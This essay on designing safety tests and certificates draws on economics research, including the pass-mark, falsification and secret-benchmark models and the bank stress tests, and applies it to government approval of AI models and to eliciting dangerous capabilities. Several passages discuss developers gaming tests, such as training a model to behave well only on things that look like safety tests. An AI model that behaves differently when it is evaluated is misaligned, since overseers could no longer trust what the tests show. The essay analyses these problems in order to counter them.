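In the release example, with a prior of 70 percent and a threshold of 90 percent, the developer's best test passes 26 percent of dangerous models and the approver gains nothing. Suppose the approver now requires a detection rate of at least 95 percent. The developer runs a test that passes every safe model and 5 percent of dangerous ones. After a pass, the posterior is

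0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.05) ≈ 0.98

and the approver's expected gain per model is 0.7 − 9 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.565. A perfect test would give it 0.7.

An approver could get almost the same outcome by announcing a threshold of 98 percent for the posterior. But which tests meet that threshold depends on the prior, which the two sides may disagree about. If the developer convinces the approver that 85 percent of models like this one are safe, a test that passes 12 percent of dangerous models is enough to reach 98 percent. A detection-rate floor keeps the test equally strict whatever the prior. The approver can also enforce a floor before anybody knows the result, when turning down a weak test is easier than turning down a model that has just passed one.

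The value of the floor depends on the default. The table shows the approver's expected gain per model.

| Prior that the model is safe | Default | No floor | 95% floor, testing optional | 95% floor, testing compulsory | Perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | No release | 0 | 0.565 | 0.565 | 0.7 |
| 0.95 | Release | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

When release is the default, a developer can avoid the minimum standard by not testing at all, so the standard helps only if testing is compulsory. With compulsory testing, the approver gets nearly all the benefit of a perfect test.

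A floor of 95 percent is also fairly easy to check. If a test catches 59 out of 59 models known to be dangerous, the approver can be 95 percent sure that its detection rate is at least 95 percent. But under the cost-to-profit rule, this floor is far too low to deter a developer that knows its model is dangerous and stands to earn billions.

### False fails and applicants who leave

The example assumes that a strict test never fails a safe model. In practice, safe and dangerous models often get similar scores. Suppose a test gives each model a risk score, and safe models average 0 while dangerous ones average 2. Scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 1 point. A model passes if its score is below a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff catches more dangerous models but also fails more safe ones.

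| Detection rate | Safe models that pass | Dangerous models released, per 100 tested | Approver's gain per 100 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% (the developer's choice) | 90% | 7 | 0 |
| 90% | 76% | 3 | 26 |
| 95% | 64% | 1.5 | 31 |
| 99% | 37% | 0.3 | 23 |
| 99.9% | 14% | 0.03 | 9 |

The approver does best with a floor of about 95 percent. Above that, it loses more from safe models that fail than it gains by stopping the last few dangerous ones. If a dangerous release did less harm, the best floor would be lower.

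Like a strict threshold, a floor can drive applicants away. The developer has a 70 percent chance of approval with the cutoff it would choose for itself, but only a 46 percent chance with a 95 percent floor. If testing costs half of what a release is worth, the developer would test without the floor but not with it. The floor would then leave the approver no better off, and the public would lose all the safe models the developer would have released. Small developers would stop applying first, because the same test costs them a larger share of what a release is worth.

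### The pass mark

In some markets the test leads to a certificate, and buyers see only whether the product has one. Sellers who choose the pass mark themselves set it too low. In the noisy-test example from DeMarzo and colleagues, an asset that barely earns the sellers' certificate is worth 19.4 percent of the value of a good asset but sells for 54 percent of it. Assets without a certificate sell for 19.4 percent, so if the weakest certified assets failed instead, they would sell for about what they are worth.

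DeMarzo and colleagues measure how informative a certificate is by the average squared gap between an asset's price and its true value. They show that the best pass mark is halfway between the prices of certified and uncertified assets. An asset worth more than the halfway point is closer to the certified price, so it should pass, and one worth less should fail. Both prices change with the pass mark, so the regulator has to find a mark that is halfway between the two prices that result from it.

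In the example, the best pass mark is a 51 percent chance that the asset is good. Certified assets then sell for 70 percent of a good asset's value and uncertified ones for 32 percent. The certificate explains about 14 percent of the variation in value, compared with 5 percent under the mark sellers choose themselves. The regulator only has to set a minimum, because sellers who are free to choose a higher mark will still choose the minimum. If the certificate has several grades, the regulator should raise the lowest pass mark for the same reason, but where to set the other grades depends on the details.

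When testing is costly, a higher mark might lead fewer sellers to take the test, but DeMarzo and colleagues prove that the benefit of a small increase outweighs this effect. Sellers had already chosen the mark that minimizes the price of an uncertified asset, so a small change barely affects that price or the number of sellers who test. In their example with varying costs, raising the mark from 43.9 to 53 percent would reduce the share of sellers who test only from 47 to 45 percent, and the certificate would explain about 15 percent more of the variation in value. Sellers would also spend less on testing. Above about 63 percent, though, buyers would know less than under the sellers' own mark.

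A minimum pass mark is less useful if one company controls the certificate. The company could respond to a higher mark by raising its fee, which would drive away more sellers.

### When a less precise test tells the market more

A less precise certificate may leave buyers better informed if sellers can choose whether to buy one. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) studies a certifier that charges sellers a fee to learn the quality of their product. As in the model by DeMarzo and colleagues, sellers can hide bad results, and buyers can't tell why a product has no certificate. Sellers can also keep their product instead of selling it.

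For example, suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A product is worth its quality to buyers and 60 percent of that to the seller. A seller who doesn't know the quality of its product would therefore not sell it for less than 0.3.

Suppose the certificate reveals quality exactly. If every seller bought one, buyers would assume that a product without one was worthless. A seller without a certificate would keep its product, so a certificate would be worth 0.2 to it, the average gain from selling. The certifier does better by charging 0.245. About 82 percent of sellers buy at that price, so the certifier earns the same revenue as it would by selling to everyone at 0.2 and issues fewer certificates. The remaining sellers offer untested products of average quality, which keeps the price of uncertified products at 0.3. Sellers will pay more for a certificate because they can hide a bad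 result and still get 0.3.

A regulator could instead require the certifier to give every product with quality below 0.6 the same grade and to reveal the exact quality of every other product. Products with the lowest grade are worth 0.3 on average, so buyers would pay at least that much for a product without a certificate. The certifier's best fee is then 0.2, and every seller buys a certificate. Prices reflect 78 percent of the variation in quality, compared with 64 percent when the certificate was exact.

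Asseyer and Weksler point to credit ratings, which have about 20 grades. Only about half of US municipal bonds are rated. The US government's Energy Star label for efficient appliances has three grades, counting products that don't qualify, and covers 96 percent of the American dishwasher market. This contrast fits their theory, but it isn't strong evidence because bonds and dishwashers differ in too many other ways.

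They also stress that informing buyers better doesn't always benefit society. In their model, every product would sell even if nobody had any information, so certificates are a waste of money. Certificates are more useful if they help people make better decisions, such as whether to invest in improving a product.

The argument for a less precise test depends on sellers being able to opt out, so it might apply to a voluntary safety label for AI products. It doesn't apply when an approver refuses untested models, because applicants then have to take the test however precise it is.

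### Effort or results

A standard can reward good results or the work that is supposed to produce them. Camboni and Carnehl (2025), in *Inputs or Outputs*, describe certificates of both kinds. Energy Star measures how much energy an appliance uses, while the international standard ISO 9001 certifies a company's procedures for managing quality, not its products. LEED, a certificate for green buildings, gives points for both.

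In their model, buyers care only about a product's quality. Suppose firms' productivity is spread evenly between 1 and 2. The quality of a firm's product is its productivity times its effort, and an effort of e costs it e²/2. Buyers see only which firms have a certificate, and for a certified product they pay the average quality of all certified products. Firms without a certificate make no effort and earn nothing.

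| Firms pass with | Firms that pass | Average quality across all firms |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of at least 3.56 | The most productive two thirds | 2.4 |
| Effort of at least 3 | All or none, depending on what buyers expect | 4.5 or 0 |
| Effort of at least 2 | All | 3 |
| Quality of at least 4.7, or effort and quality of at least 2.8 each | All | 4.1 |

The first row shows the best test that depends only on quality. Under this test, the most productive firm passes with an effort of 1.8, while the least productive firm that passes needs 2.7. This is wasteful because extra effort by productive firms would improve quality the most.

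A test of effort makes every firm work equally hard, but it doesn't guarantee good products. If the test requires an effort of 3 and buyers expect every firm to pass, they pay 4.5, which just covers the cost. If buyers suspect that only the least productive firms would seek a certificate, they pay only 3. Then no firm applies, so buyers never find out they were wrong. Lowering the required effort to 2 removes this risk, because even the most suspicious buyers would pay enough to cover the cost.

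The combined test avoids most of the trade-off. Every certified product has a quality of at least 2.8, so buyers never pay less than that. The most productive firm can reach a quality of 4.7 at a cost of 2.76, so it applies even if suspicious buyers pay only 2.8. Once buyers see that certified products are good, they pay more, and the other firms apply too. Camboni and Carnehl prove that the best pass-fail test for a cautious designer always has this form, with one threshold for effort and two for quality. A designer who could count on optimistic buyers would test only effort.

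A regulator could set a minimum detection rate, which is a standard for results, or a minimum number of hours that experts must spend probing an AI model, which is a standard for effort. A highly skilled team could reach the minimum detection rate without much work, and a developer could meet an hours requirement with useless probing. A regulator could instead require both a moderate detection rate and a minimum number of hours, and waive the hours for a developer whose test has a very high detection rate.

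The model assumes that firms can hide their effort or quality but can't fake them, and that the designer ignores what the effort costs firms. The first assumption matters a lot for any standard that relies on the applicant's own records.

### Tests that applicants can cheat

Some applicants can make a product look better during a test than it really is. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) give the example of carmakers that installed "defeat devices", software that reduced a car's emissions only during tests. Their paper, *Test Design under Falsification*, studies how an approver should design a test if it knows that applicants may secretly cheat in this way and that cheating costs more the further the fake result is from the truth.

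Suppose products' true scores are spread evenly between −3 and 2, and the approver wants to approve those that score 0 or more. Approval is worth 1 to the applicant, and faking a score d points above the true one costs 2d/(1 + d). Faking a score one point too high therefore costs 1, the same as approval is worth. If the approver sets the pass mark at 0, applicants whose products have true scores as low as −1 will cheat and pass.

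The approver should set the pass mark at 1 instead. An applicant whose product has a true score below 0 would have to fake more than one point, which costs more than approval is worth. An applicant whose product has a true score between 0 and 1 gains by faking a 1, so the product passes. The approver then approves exactly the products it wants, but only because some applicants with good products cheat. In total, applicants with good products spend nearly a third of the value of their approvals on faking.

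If faking costs less, even the highest possible pass mark isn't enough to deter it. When faking costs 65 percent as much as before, the approver has to set the pass mark at 2 and approve some slightly bad products at random, up to 13 percent of the time, so that applicants have no reason to cheat. When it costs half as much, the approver also has to reject 20 percent of good products. If faking is free, the test is useless because every product gets the same result.

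If the approver can detect cheating and commit to refusing every applicant that cheats, it solves the problem. If it can detect cheating but can't make that commitment, it will be tempted to approve a product whenever the evidence is still good enough, and the applicant will cheat up to that point. In the release example, suppose a perfect test exists, faking is free, and the approver can see how often the developer fakes results but can't commit to refusing. The developer will then make 26 percent of dangerous models look safe, and the approver will gain nothing, the same as without a floor.

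Perez-Richet and Skreta show that adding a third result to the test can fix this. Suppose 91 percent of safe models get a "pass" and the rest a "borderline", while 2.4 percent of dangerous models get a "borderline" and the rest a "fail". If the developer doesn't cheat, a borderline result leaves the approver exactly 90 percent confident that the model is safe, which is just enough for approval. If the developer makes some dangerous models look safe, a few of them will get borderline results. The approver's confidence in borderline models then drops below 90 percent, so it refuses them all, including 9 percent of all safe models. This loss cancels out what the developer would gain by cheating, so the developer has no reason to cheat. The approver gains 64 per hundred models, compared with 70 if it knew the truth about each one.

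They also find that when there are only two kinds of product, good and bad, the best test has a continuous range of results and gives the approver at least half of what it would gain from knowing the truth, even if faking is free. This result requires the approver to see exactly how much the applicant cheats, which few regulators can do.

AI developers might find it easy to cheat, since they could train a model to behave well on anything that looks like a safety test. A stricter pass mark won't help much against this, so the approver has to find ways to detect cheating or make it harder, for example by using test questions the developer hasn't seen.

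### Secret test questions

A developer that knows what a test will cover has little reason to work on anything else. Truong, Wang and colleagues model this in *Strategic Evaluation* for AI benchmarks, the sets of tasks that evaluators use to compare AI models. In their model, many tasks matter to society, but the evaluator knows about only some of them. The developer may know about others and wants the highest score it can get.

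If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer improves its model only on those. Truong and colleagues prove that no such test can guarantee the best outcome for society. An evaluator that keeps its tasks secret and scores the model on one chosen at random can do better, because the developer has to prepare for every task it thinks might come up.

For example, suppose ten tasks are equally important and the evaluator can test only four of them. If the evaluator publishes the four, or the developer learns them some other way, the developer ignores the other six. If the evaluator keeps them secret and the developer thinks any of the ten could come up, the developer works on all ten. Secrecy works here because the developer overestimates what the evaluator can test. Truong and colleagues show that the loss to society is small if the developer's guesses about what will be on the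 test match what is important.

The advantage of secrecy fades as the developer sees more of the test. Scoring the model on a single task gives a very noisy result, so evaluators want to use more tasks in each round. But each round shows the developer which tasks the evaluator has. After the developer has seen m tasks, the most that society can lose is proportional to

m / (m + F)

where F is the total number of tasks that matter. Suppose F is 400. If the evaluator uses 4 tasks per round, this limit reaches 9 percent of its maximum after ten rounds. If it uses 32, the limit reaches 44 percent.

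The evaluator can counter this by continually adding tasks it had missed, for instance after users report a failure that the test didn't predict. This makes the developer's knowledge of old tasks less useful. The faster the evaluator fills these gaps, the more tasks it can reveal. Truong and colleagues give a formula for the best number to reveal per round. With 400 tasks, and scores that typically vary by 0.5 from task to task, that number is three or four if the evaluator replaces a tenth of its test each round, and about five if it replaces a fifth.

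They tested these ideas in simulations using 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The simulated evaluator knew about only four of the eight skills the tasks required. Without corrections, the gap between the developer's effort and what society needed grew in each round. With corrections, it grew at first and then shrank. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and rarely updating them, which they say is how many benchmarks work today. Updating quickly may be hard, though. HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks for language models, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year.

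Secret tests also make it harder for outsiders to check whether the evaluator is being fair. As a compromise, the evaluator could publish the method and the required detection rate, keep the current questions secret, and release old questions once it has replaced them.

Truong and colleagues assume that the developer can raise its score only by improving the model, so their result doesn't cover a developer that fakes good behaviour. Their solution also requires someone other than the developer to write the questions. A developer that writes its own test already knows what is in it. An approver that lets developers run their own tests could still require them to include some questions from an outside body, unseen until the day of the test.

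### Standards that shift the work to someone else

A standard can also lower safety if it applies to the wrong company. Many AI products involve two companies, one that develops a general-purpose model and another that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak safety requirement for the second company can make the final product less safe than no requirement would.

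In a simple version of their model, the general developer first brings its model to some level of safety, and the specialist then adds more. Each company pays the square of the amount of safety it adds. The product earns revenue equal to its final level of safety, and the companies split it equally.

| Minimum safety requirement | Safety added by the general developer | Final safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
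|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 for the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the general developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a requirement, each company adds 0.25 to safety, for a total of 0.50. If the specialist must reach 0.38, the general developer can stop working on safety because it knows the specialist will have to do the work. The specialist does only what the rule requires, so final safety falls to 0.38. Any requirement between about 0.38 and 0.5 lowers safety in this example. Laufer and colleagues prove that some requirement lowers safety however the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

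A strict requirement on the specialist alone raises safety, but the general developer takes all the profit. Requirements on both companies can make the product safer and leave both better off than without rules. Each company would like the other to do more but can't rely on the other's promise, and the rules require both to do more.

The model assumes that everyone can measure safety and that customers pay for it. Customers may not pay for protection against harm to other people, in which case both companies would do less safety work without rules than the model predicts. The model covers safety work in general and doesn't mention testing, but the same incentive could affect tests. If the law required only the company selling a medical chatbot to test for dangerous advice, the developer of the underlying AI model could cut back on its own tests, even though it knows that model better and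 can fix problems for every product built on it. A regulator that sets a minimum for specialists' tests should therefore also set one for the general developer's tests.

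## Deciding how much a regulator-run test should reveal: bank stress tests

A regulator can run the test itself, as bank regulators do, instead of policing the tests that applicants design. In a supervisory stress test, the regulator describes an imaginary recession and estimates how much each large bank would lose in it and how much capital the bank would have left. Capital is the money a bank's owners have at stake, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. In the 2026 American scenario, unemployment peaks at 10 percent, house prices fall by about 30 percent and commercial property prices fall by 39 percent (summarized in RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests*, 2026).

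Since 2020 the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, has used the result to set each bank's capital requirement. The part based on the test, called the stress capital buffer, equals the fall in the bank's capital ratio during the imaginary recession plus a year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5 percent. A bank whose ratio would fall from 12 to 8.5 percent, and which plans dividends worth 0.5 percent, gets a buffer of 4 percent.

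A bank that designed its own test could choose a recession that its loans would survive. When the regulator chooses the scenario and decides what to publish, the bank loses this advantage, but the regulator may have its own reasons to publish vague results. Banks rely on money that depositors and investors can withdraw at short notice, so bad news about a bank can start a run and cause the failure that people fear. Michael Barr, a Fed governor who worked at the Treasury in 2009, describes the first American test as an emergency measure to restore confidence in banks (*Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, 2025). A regulator with that goal is trying to persuade investors.

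### Why a regulator may pass weak banks

*Stress tests and information disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) is the standard analysis. To illustrate its main idea, suppose that 100 banks need new funding to survive, and that 60 are sound and 40 are weak. Investors can't tell them apart, and they fund a group of banks only if at least 75 percent of it is sound.

| What the regulator publishes | What investors see | Banks saved |
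|---|---|---|
| Nothing | One group, 60% sound | 0 |
| Every bank's condition | 60 sound banks and 40 weak ones | 60 |
| A pass for the 60 sound banks and 20 weak ones | A passing group, 75% sound | 80 |

This is the courtroom example again, with the regulator as the prosecutor and investors as the judge, so the regulator can save at most 0.6/0.75, or 80 percent, of the banks.

Passing weak banks costs the sound banks money. A threshold of 75 percent means that investors lose three times as much on a weak bank as they earn on a sound one, say 3 and 1. If investors compete to fund banks, full disclosure lets the 60 sound banks keep the whole gain of 60. When 20 weak banks also pass, investors' losses on them equal that gain, so the sound banks have to accept worse terms. The regulator should prefer to pass weak banks only if a weak bank's failure would cost the rest of the economy more than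 3, for instance because other banks have lent to it.

Full disclosure is better if weak banks can fail without much harm to others, or if the government has the money to rescue them openly. It also gives banks a stronger reason to become sound, because doing so raises a weak bank's chance of funding from zero to 100 percent. If half of the weak banks pass the test, becoming sound raises that chance only from 50 to 100 percent.

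Disclosing nothing is better when investors are already confident. If 80 of the 100 banks were sound, investors would fund all of them without a test, and full disclosure would cause 20 to fail. In an earlier version of their paper, Goldstein and Leitner conclude that regulators should disclose nothing in normal times and only part of what they know in bad times. The reason is the Hirshleifer effect, in which information can destroy insurance by arriving too early. Just as nobody will insure a house that is already on fire, banks can share risks only while nobody knows which of them will need help.

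Sound banks may try to leave the group. If ten of them proved their condition by opening their books to investors, the remaining 50 could support only 16 weak banks, and the total number of banks saved would fall from 80 to 76.

To keep the best banks in the group, a regulator may have to give the worst banks a better grade than banks in less trouble. Suppose a bank survives if it can sell its assets for at least 1. An excellent bank has assets worth 2 and won't join a group whose assets sell for less than 1.2. A good bank has assets worth 1.4 and will accept 1. One excellent bank can then support about 2.7 weak banks with assets worth 0.9, or 1.1 very weak ones with assets worth 0.5. One good bank can support 4 weak banks or 0.8 very weak ones. The regulator therefore saves more banks by grouping the very weak with the excellent and the weak with the good. Goldstein and Leitner find that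 the best disclosure rule sometimes reverses grades in this way, though a real regulator would struggle to defend it in public.

A regulator might also be lenient because investors can catch some of its mistakes. *Market Information in Banking Supervision* (Ding, Guembel and Ozanne, 2024) studies stress tests of banks whose securities trade on a market. Speculators have a reason to look for bad banks that passed, so market prices help correct false passes but not false fails. The best test in the model is therefore lenient and has only a few possible results.

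### Regulators that can't commit

The regulator can save 80 banks only if it keeps to its plan after learning which banks are weak. Otherwise it would pass the other 20 as well, and investors would ignore its passes and fund no banks, just as the judge ignores a prosecutor who can't commit. If the regulator can't commit but can publish evidence that investors can check, it can still save 60 banks through full disclosure, 20 fewer than with commitment.

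If the weak banks differ from one another, the regulator can announce a pass mark that the 20 least weak will reach. If they are all alike, it has to pass half of them at random, which is harder for investors to check. *Bayesian Persuasion and Cryptography* (Azar 2026), a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studies this problem. A certificate could prove that each published result came from the announced lottery. But a regulator that sees the draw before publishing it can withhold a result it dislikes. If it can also draw again, one extra draw for each weak bank that fails would let 30 of the 40 weak banks pass on average. Only 67 percent of the passing banks would then be sound, so investors would fund none of them.

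Azar proposes hiding the draw from the regulator. The bank locks in its balance-sheet figures with cryptography, and an auditor or the regulator confirms them. A joint computation then draws the result and sends it straight to depositors. The regulator can still refuse to take part once it knows the bank's condition, but everybody sees the refusal. An ordinary certificate is not enough, because Azar proves that any method with these properties is as powerful as secure two-party computation, a technique that lets two parties calculate something together while each learns only its own part of the answer.

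The paper is purely theoretical. Its method can't ensure that the bank's figures are true, so it still needs honest auditors. A regulator would also have to explain to a bank why it failed by lottery while an identical rival passed.

### What investors learned from real tests

The first American test was much harsher than the European tests that followed.

| Test | Banks tested | Banks that fell short | Total shortfall |
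|---|---|---|---|
| United States, May 2009 | 19 | 10 | $75 billion |
| Europe, July 2010 | 91 | 7 | €3.5 billion |
| Europe, July 2011 | 90 | 8 | €2.5 billion |

In 2009 American regulators estimated that the 19 banks they tested could lose $599 billion over two years, and published the figures for each bank. Nine of the ten banks that needed more capital raised enough by the November deadline. The Treasury had promised to supply capital that banks couldn't raise privately, and it provided another $3.8 billion to the tenth, the car lender GMAC. This promise made it much less dangerous for the regulators to publish bad news.

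Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, studied share prices around the release of the stress test results. Investors had largely worked out which banks would need capital, but not how much they would need. Banks with larger shortfalls than investors expected lost value compared with the others.

Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2017), in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, also covered later American tests. They measured the size of price changes regardless of direction, because if half the banks' shares rise 3 percent and half fall 3 percent, the average change is zero even though investors have learned a lot. They found unusually large price changes and heavy trading after the Fed published results, especially for riskier banks and those with more debt.

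Several banks passed the European tests and soon needed rescue. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland passed in July 2010. Four months later Ireland needed an €85 billion rescue, largely because of its banks. In March 2011 the Irish central bank ran a stricter test and concluded that these two banks needed €18.5 billion, more than five times the total shortfall the 2010 test had found across Europe.

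The 2011 test had a pass mark of 5 percent. Dexia, a French and Belgian bank, scored 10.4 percent in July, and governments had to break it up in October. Spain's Bankia scored 5.4 percent and asked for €19 billion in public money the following May.

When this many banks pass, a pass can't persuade a worried investor. Suppose an investor thinks that 40 of every 100 banks are weak, and 8 fail. Even if all 8 are weak, only 60 of the 92 banks that passed are sound, or 65 percent, below the 75 percent needed for funding.

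This record doesn't prove that European regulators were trying to hide bad news. Dexia failed because it lost its short-term funding, while the test measured only capital. But regulators did have a motive to leave out most government bonds, as the 2010 test did by counting losses only on those in banks' trading portfolios. Few governments wanted an official test to suggest that one of them might default. The banks also did the calculations themselves under common rules before supervisors checked them, so they still had some influence over their results.

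In 2011, the European regulators released more than 3,000 figures for each bank, including its holdings of government debt, so investors could calculate the effect of a default for themselves. A test with a lenient pass mark can still be informative if the regulator publishes the figures behind it.

### Should banks know how the test works?

Regulators also have to decide what to tell banks before the test. A bank that knows the regulator's model can buy assets whose risk the model underestimates. Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, warned in 2016 that full disclosure would let firms "game the system". Banks complain that they can fail unexpectedly, despite their best efforts, when the model is secret. Leitner and Williams (2020) weigh these two concerns in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*.

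In their model, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows how the risky asset would do in a crisis, but the regulator has only an imperfect estimate. The bank wants the risky asset regardless of how it would do, but if it buys that asset and fails the test, it must switch to the safe one and suffers a penalty, such as a fall in its share price.

An example with 100 banks shows what secrecy does. Half could buy a risky asset that would survive a crisis and is worth 1 to society. The other half could buy one that wouldn't survive and is worth -2 to society. Every bank earns 1 if it buys the asset and passes. A strict test passes 80 percent of the good assets and 20 percent of the bad ones. An easy test passes 95 percent of the good assets and 50 percent of the bad ones. The table shows society's total gain.

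| Regulator's model | Banks' penalty for failing | Strict test | Easy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Any | 20 | −2.5 |
| Secret | 2 | 40 | 47.5 |
| Secret | 5 | 0 | 47.5 |
| Secret | 0.1 for half the banks, 100 for the rest | 10 | −1.25 |

If the model is public, each bank checks whether its asset will pass and buys it if it will. Under the strict test, banks buy 40 good assets and 10 bad ones, for a gain of 40 − 20 = 20. If the model is secret and the penalty is 2, a bank with a bad asset expects to lose by buying it, because the asset has an 80 percent chance of failing. Only banks with good assets buy, and 40 of their 50 assets pass.

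With a penalty of 5, secrecy also deters the banks with good assets, so society gains nothing from the strict test. The regulator can fix this by making the test easier, so that banks with good assets buy while a 50 percent chance of failing still deters the others. Leitner and Williams prove that secrecy is always better than full disclosure if the regulator can adjust the pass mark freely.

The last row shows why it may not be able to. Some banks hardly mind failing and others mind a great deal, so no single pass mark suits both. Publishing the model and using the strict test gives a gain of 20, more than either secret test. Leitner and Williams find that publishing the model can be better than keeping it secret if the regulator must use the same pass mark for very different banks.

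A regulator can also reveal only part of what it knows, for example by publicly approving the assets that its model rates most highly and saying nothing about the rest. Banks that hear nothing become more cautious, so the regulator can use an easier test without encouraging as many bad purchases. But banks with approved assets will buy them even if they know the assets are bad. Leitner and Williams find that partial disclosure can still be worthwhile when banks lose little by failing or are very keen on risk.

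Even publishing examples of a model's results can change what banks do. In 2019 the Fed began publishing its models' estimated losses on hypothetical loan portfolios. Leitner and Williams warn that many banks might copy those portfolios because their stress-test results are predictable, and then all lose money at the same time.

### The Fed publishes its models

The Fed has since moved much further toward openness. In December 2024 it said it would change the test, and groups representing the large banks sued that month to demand more transparency and a say in the rules. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) asked the public to comment on its models, its method for designing scenarios, and the scenarios for the 2026 test.

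In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) adopted scenarios much like the ones it had proposed. It also froze banks' stress capital buffers until 2027, when it could calculate them with models that took the comments into account, so the 2026 test changed no bank's buffer. The test produced the smallest fall in the banks' total capital since the 2020 reform, according to *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026).

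Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reports that the Fed's board voted 6 to 1 on September 30, 2026 to make the new approach permanent. The Fed will ask for comments every year on its scenarios and on significant changes to its models. 鲍, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that banks with large trading operations will face two hypothetical market crashes each year, and the Fed will count the one that causes the larger loss. 鲍 also reports that from 2028 each bank's buffer will depend on the average of its last two results, and that the Fed expects the changes to make capital requirements about 50 percent less volatile without changing their overall level much.

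Averaging alone could produce a reduction of that size. Each new result replaces the one from two years earlier, so the average moves by half of the difference between them. If results vary independently from year to year, the typical change in the buffer is therefore half as large as it would be without averaging. But when a bank suddenly takes more risk, its buffer reflects only half of the effect in the first year.

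Barr cast the only vote against the reforms. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), he predicted that disclosure would lead to less cautious models and gaming by banks, and that the test would then give "illusory comfort". In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (Barr, 2026), he argued that asking for comments on models makes the tests stagnate, and gave the freeze on buffers as an example.

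A bank can game the test without reporting false figures. Suppose two kinds of loan would both lose 8 percent in a recession, but the Fed's model predicts 8 percent for one and only 5 percent for the other. A bank that moves a tenth of its assets from the first kind to the second cuts its predicted losses by 0.3 percent of its assets without becoming any safer. However, the Fed tests 32 very different banks with the same models, and Leitner and Williams find that publishing the models can be better in that situation. They also dispute Tarullo's view that a regulator must always raise capital requirements if it publishes its models.

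Asking for comments carries a separate risk that the corrections will be one-sided. Suppose the Fed's models contain ten errors of equal size, five that overstate losses and five that understate them. Banks have an incentive to point out only the first five. The Fed could accept only valid criticisms and still end up with models that understate losses overall. It would need someone other than the banks, such as its own staff or independent researchers, to look for the remaining errors.

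The new buffers won't take effect until 2027, so nobody can yet measure how much banks will exploit the published models. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, would use the test to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions rather than to set capital requirements. Banks would then have less to gain by gaming it.

### Government tests of AI models

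The argument for passing weak banks doesn't carry over to AI. Bad news can make a bank fail, because depositors may withdraw their money, but an AI model doesn't become more dangerous when people learn that it is dangerous. Passing a weak bank may let it survive on new funding, but passing a dangerous model along with safe ones doesn't make it any less dangerous. A bad result may drive away the developer's customers or investors, but a safety regulator has no reason to prevent that.

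Governments can have other motives to blur a result. They may use the model themselves, want a domestic company to stay ahead of foreign rivals, or want to avoid embarrassment because they have already approved it. So they also need to publish the pass mark before the test and commit in advance to publishing the result, whatever it is. Azar's reasoning suggests sending the result to the public and the approving officials at the same moment, a simple precaution that needs no cryptography. The public version can leave out details that would help criminals, such as how a model broke into a computer system.

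Keeping the test questions secret makes sense for AI too, but secrecy does less to deter bad applicants if the penalty for failing is small. A developer that can adjust its model and try again next week is like the bank with a penalty of 0.1, and will submit a model it expects to fail. As with hidden runs, limiting attempts or charging a fee for each one would help.

Like banks, AI developers have reason to point out only the test errors that hurt them, so a government that asks for comments on its tests should pay outside researchers to look for dangers that the tests miss.

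Outside researchers can also probe a model after its release, much as speculators look for bad banks that passed. This outside scrutiny is a weaker argument for a lenient test than it is in banking, because a dangerous model may do serious harm before anyone finds the problem, and nobody can recall a model once the developer has let people download it.

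## Judging how hard an AI developer looked for dangerous capabilities

An AI developer that tests a new model for dangerous capabilities often reports that it found none. This could mean that the model has no such capabilities, or that nobody tried hard enough to bring them out. Trying to bring out a model's capabilities is called elicitation, and it includes prompting the model in different ways, giving it tools, fine-tuning it (training it further on chosen examples) and making repeated attempts. An approver has to work out how much elicitation the developer did before deciding how much weight to give a negative result.

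### How many failed attempts are enough

Suppose the approver is 70 percent confident that a model has no dangerous capability, and needs 90 percent to approve it. If the capability exists, each elicitation technique has a 20 percent chance of finding it, whatever happened with the others. After n techniques have failed, the approver's confidence should be

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8ⁿ)

This gives 82 percent after three failures, just under 90 percent after six, 92 percent after seven and 96 percent after ten. A developer that wants only approval stops at seven. An eighth attempt would have just under a 2 percent chance of finding something, in which case the developer would lose its approval, and finding nothing would bring it no benefit.

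Seven techniques together have a detection rate of 79 percent, and the approver gains 13 per hundred models, on the same scale as before. If the developer had tried ten techniques, the approver would have gained 41. Meeting a minimum detection rate of 95 percent would take 14 techniques and raise the gain to 58.

The 20 percent figure is hard to know in practice. An approver could estimate it by giving the testers some models with a known hidden capability and counting how often they find it with each technique.

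### When attempts miss the same things

Ten ways of wording a question are not ten independent techniques, because all ten will miss a capability that appears only when the model can run code. Suppose some dangerous capabilities are beyond every technique the developer uses, and the rest are easy enough to find that a single attempt still succeeds 20 percent of the time on average.

| Dangerous capabilities that no technique in use can find | Confidence after 3 failures | After 7 | After 10 | Failures needed for 90% |
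|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 92% | 96% | 7 |
| 20% | 81% | 88% | 90% | 10 |
| 50% | 79% | 82% | 82% | No number is enough |

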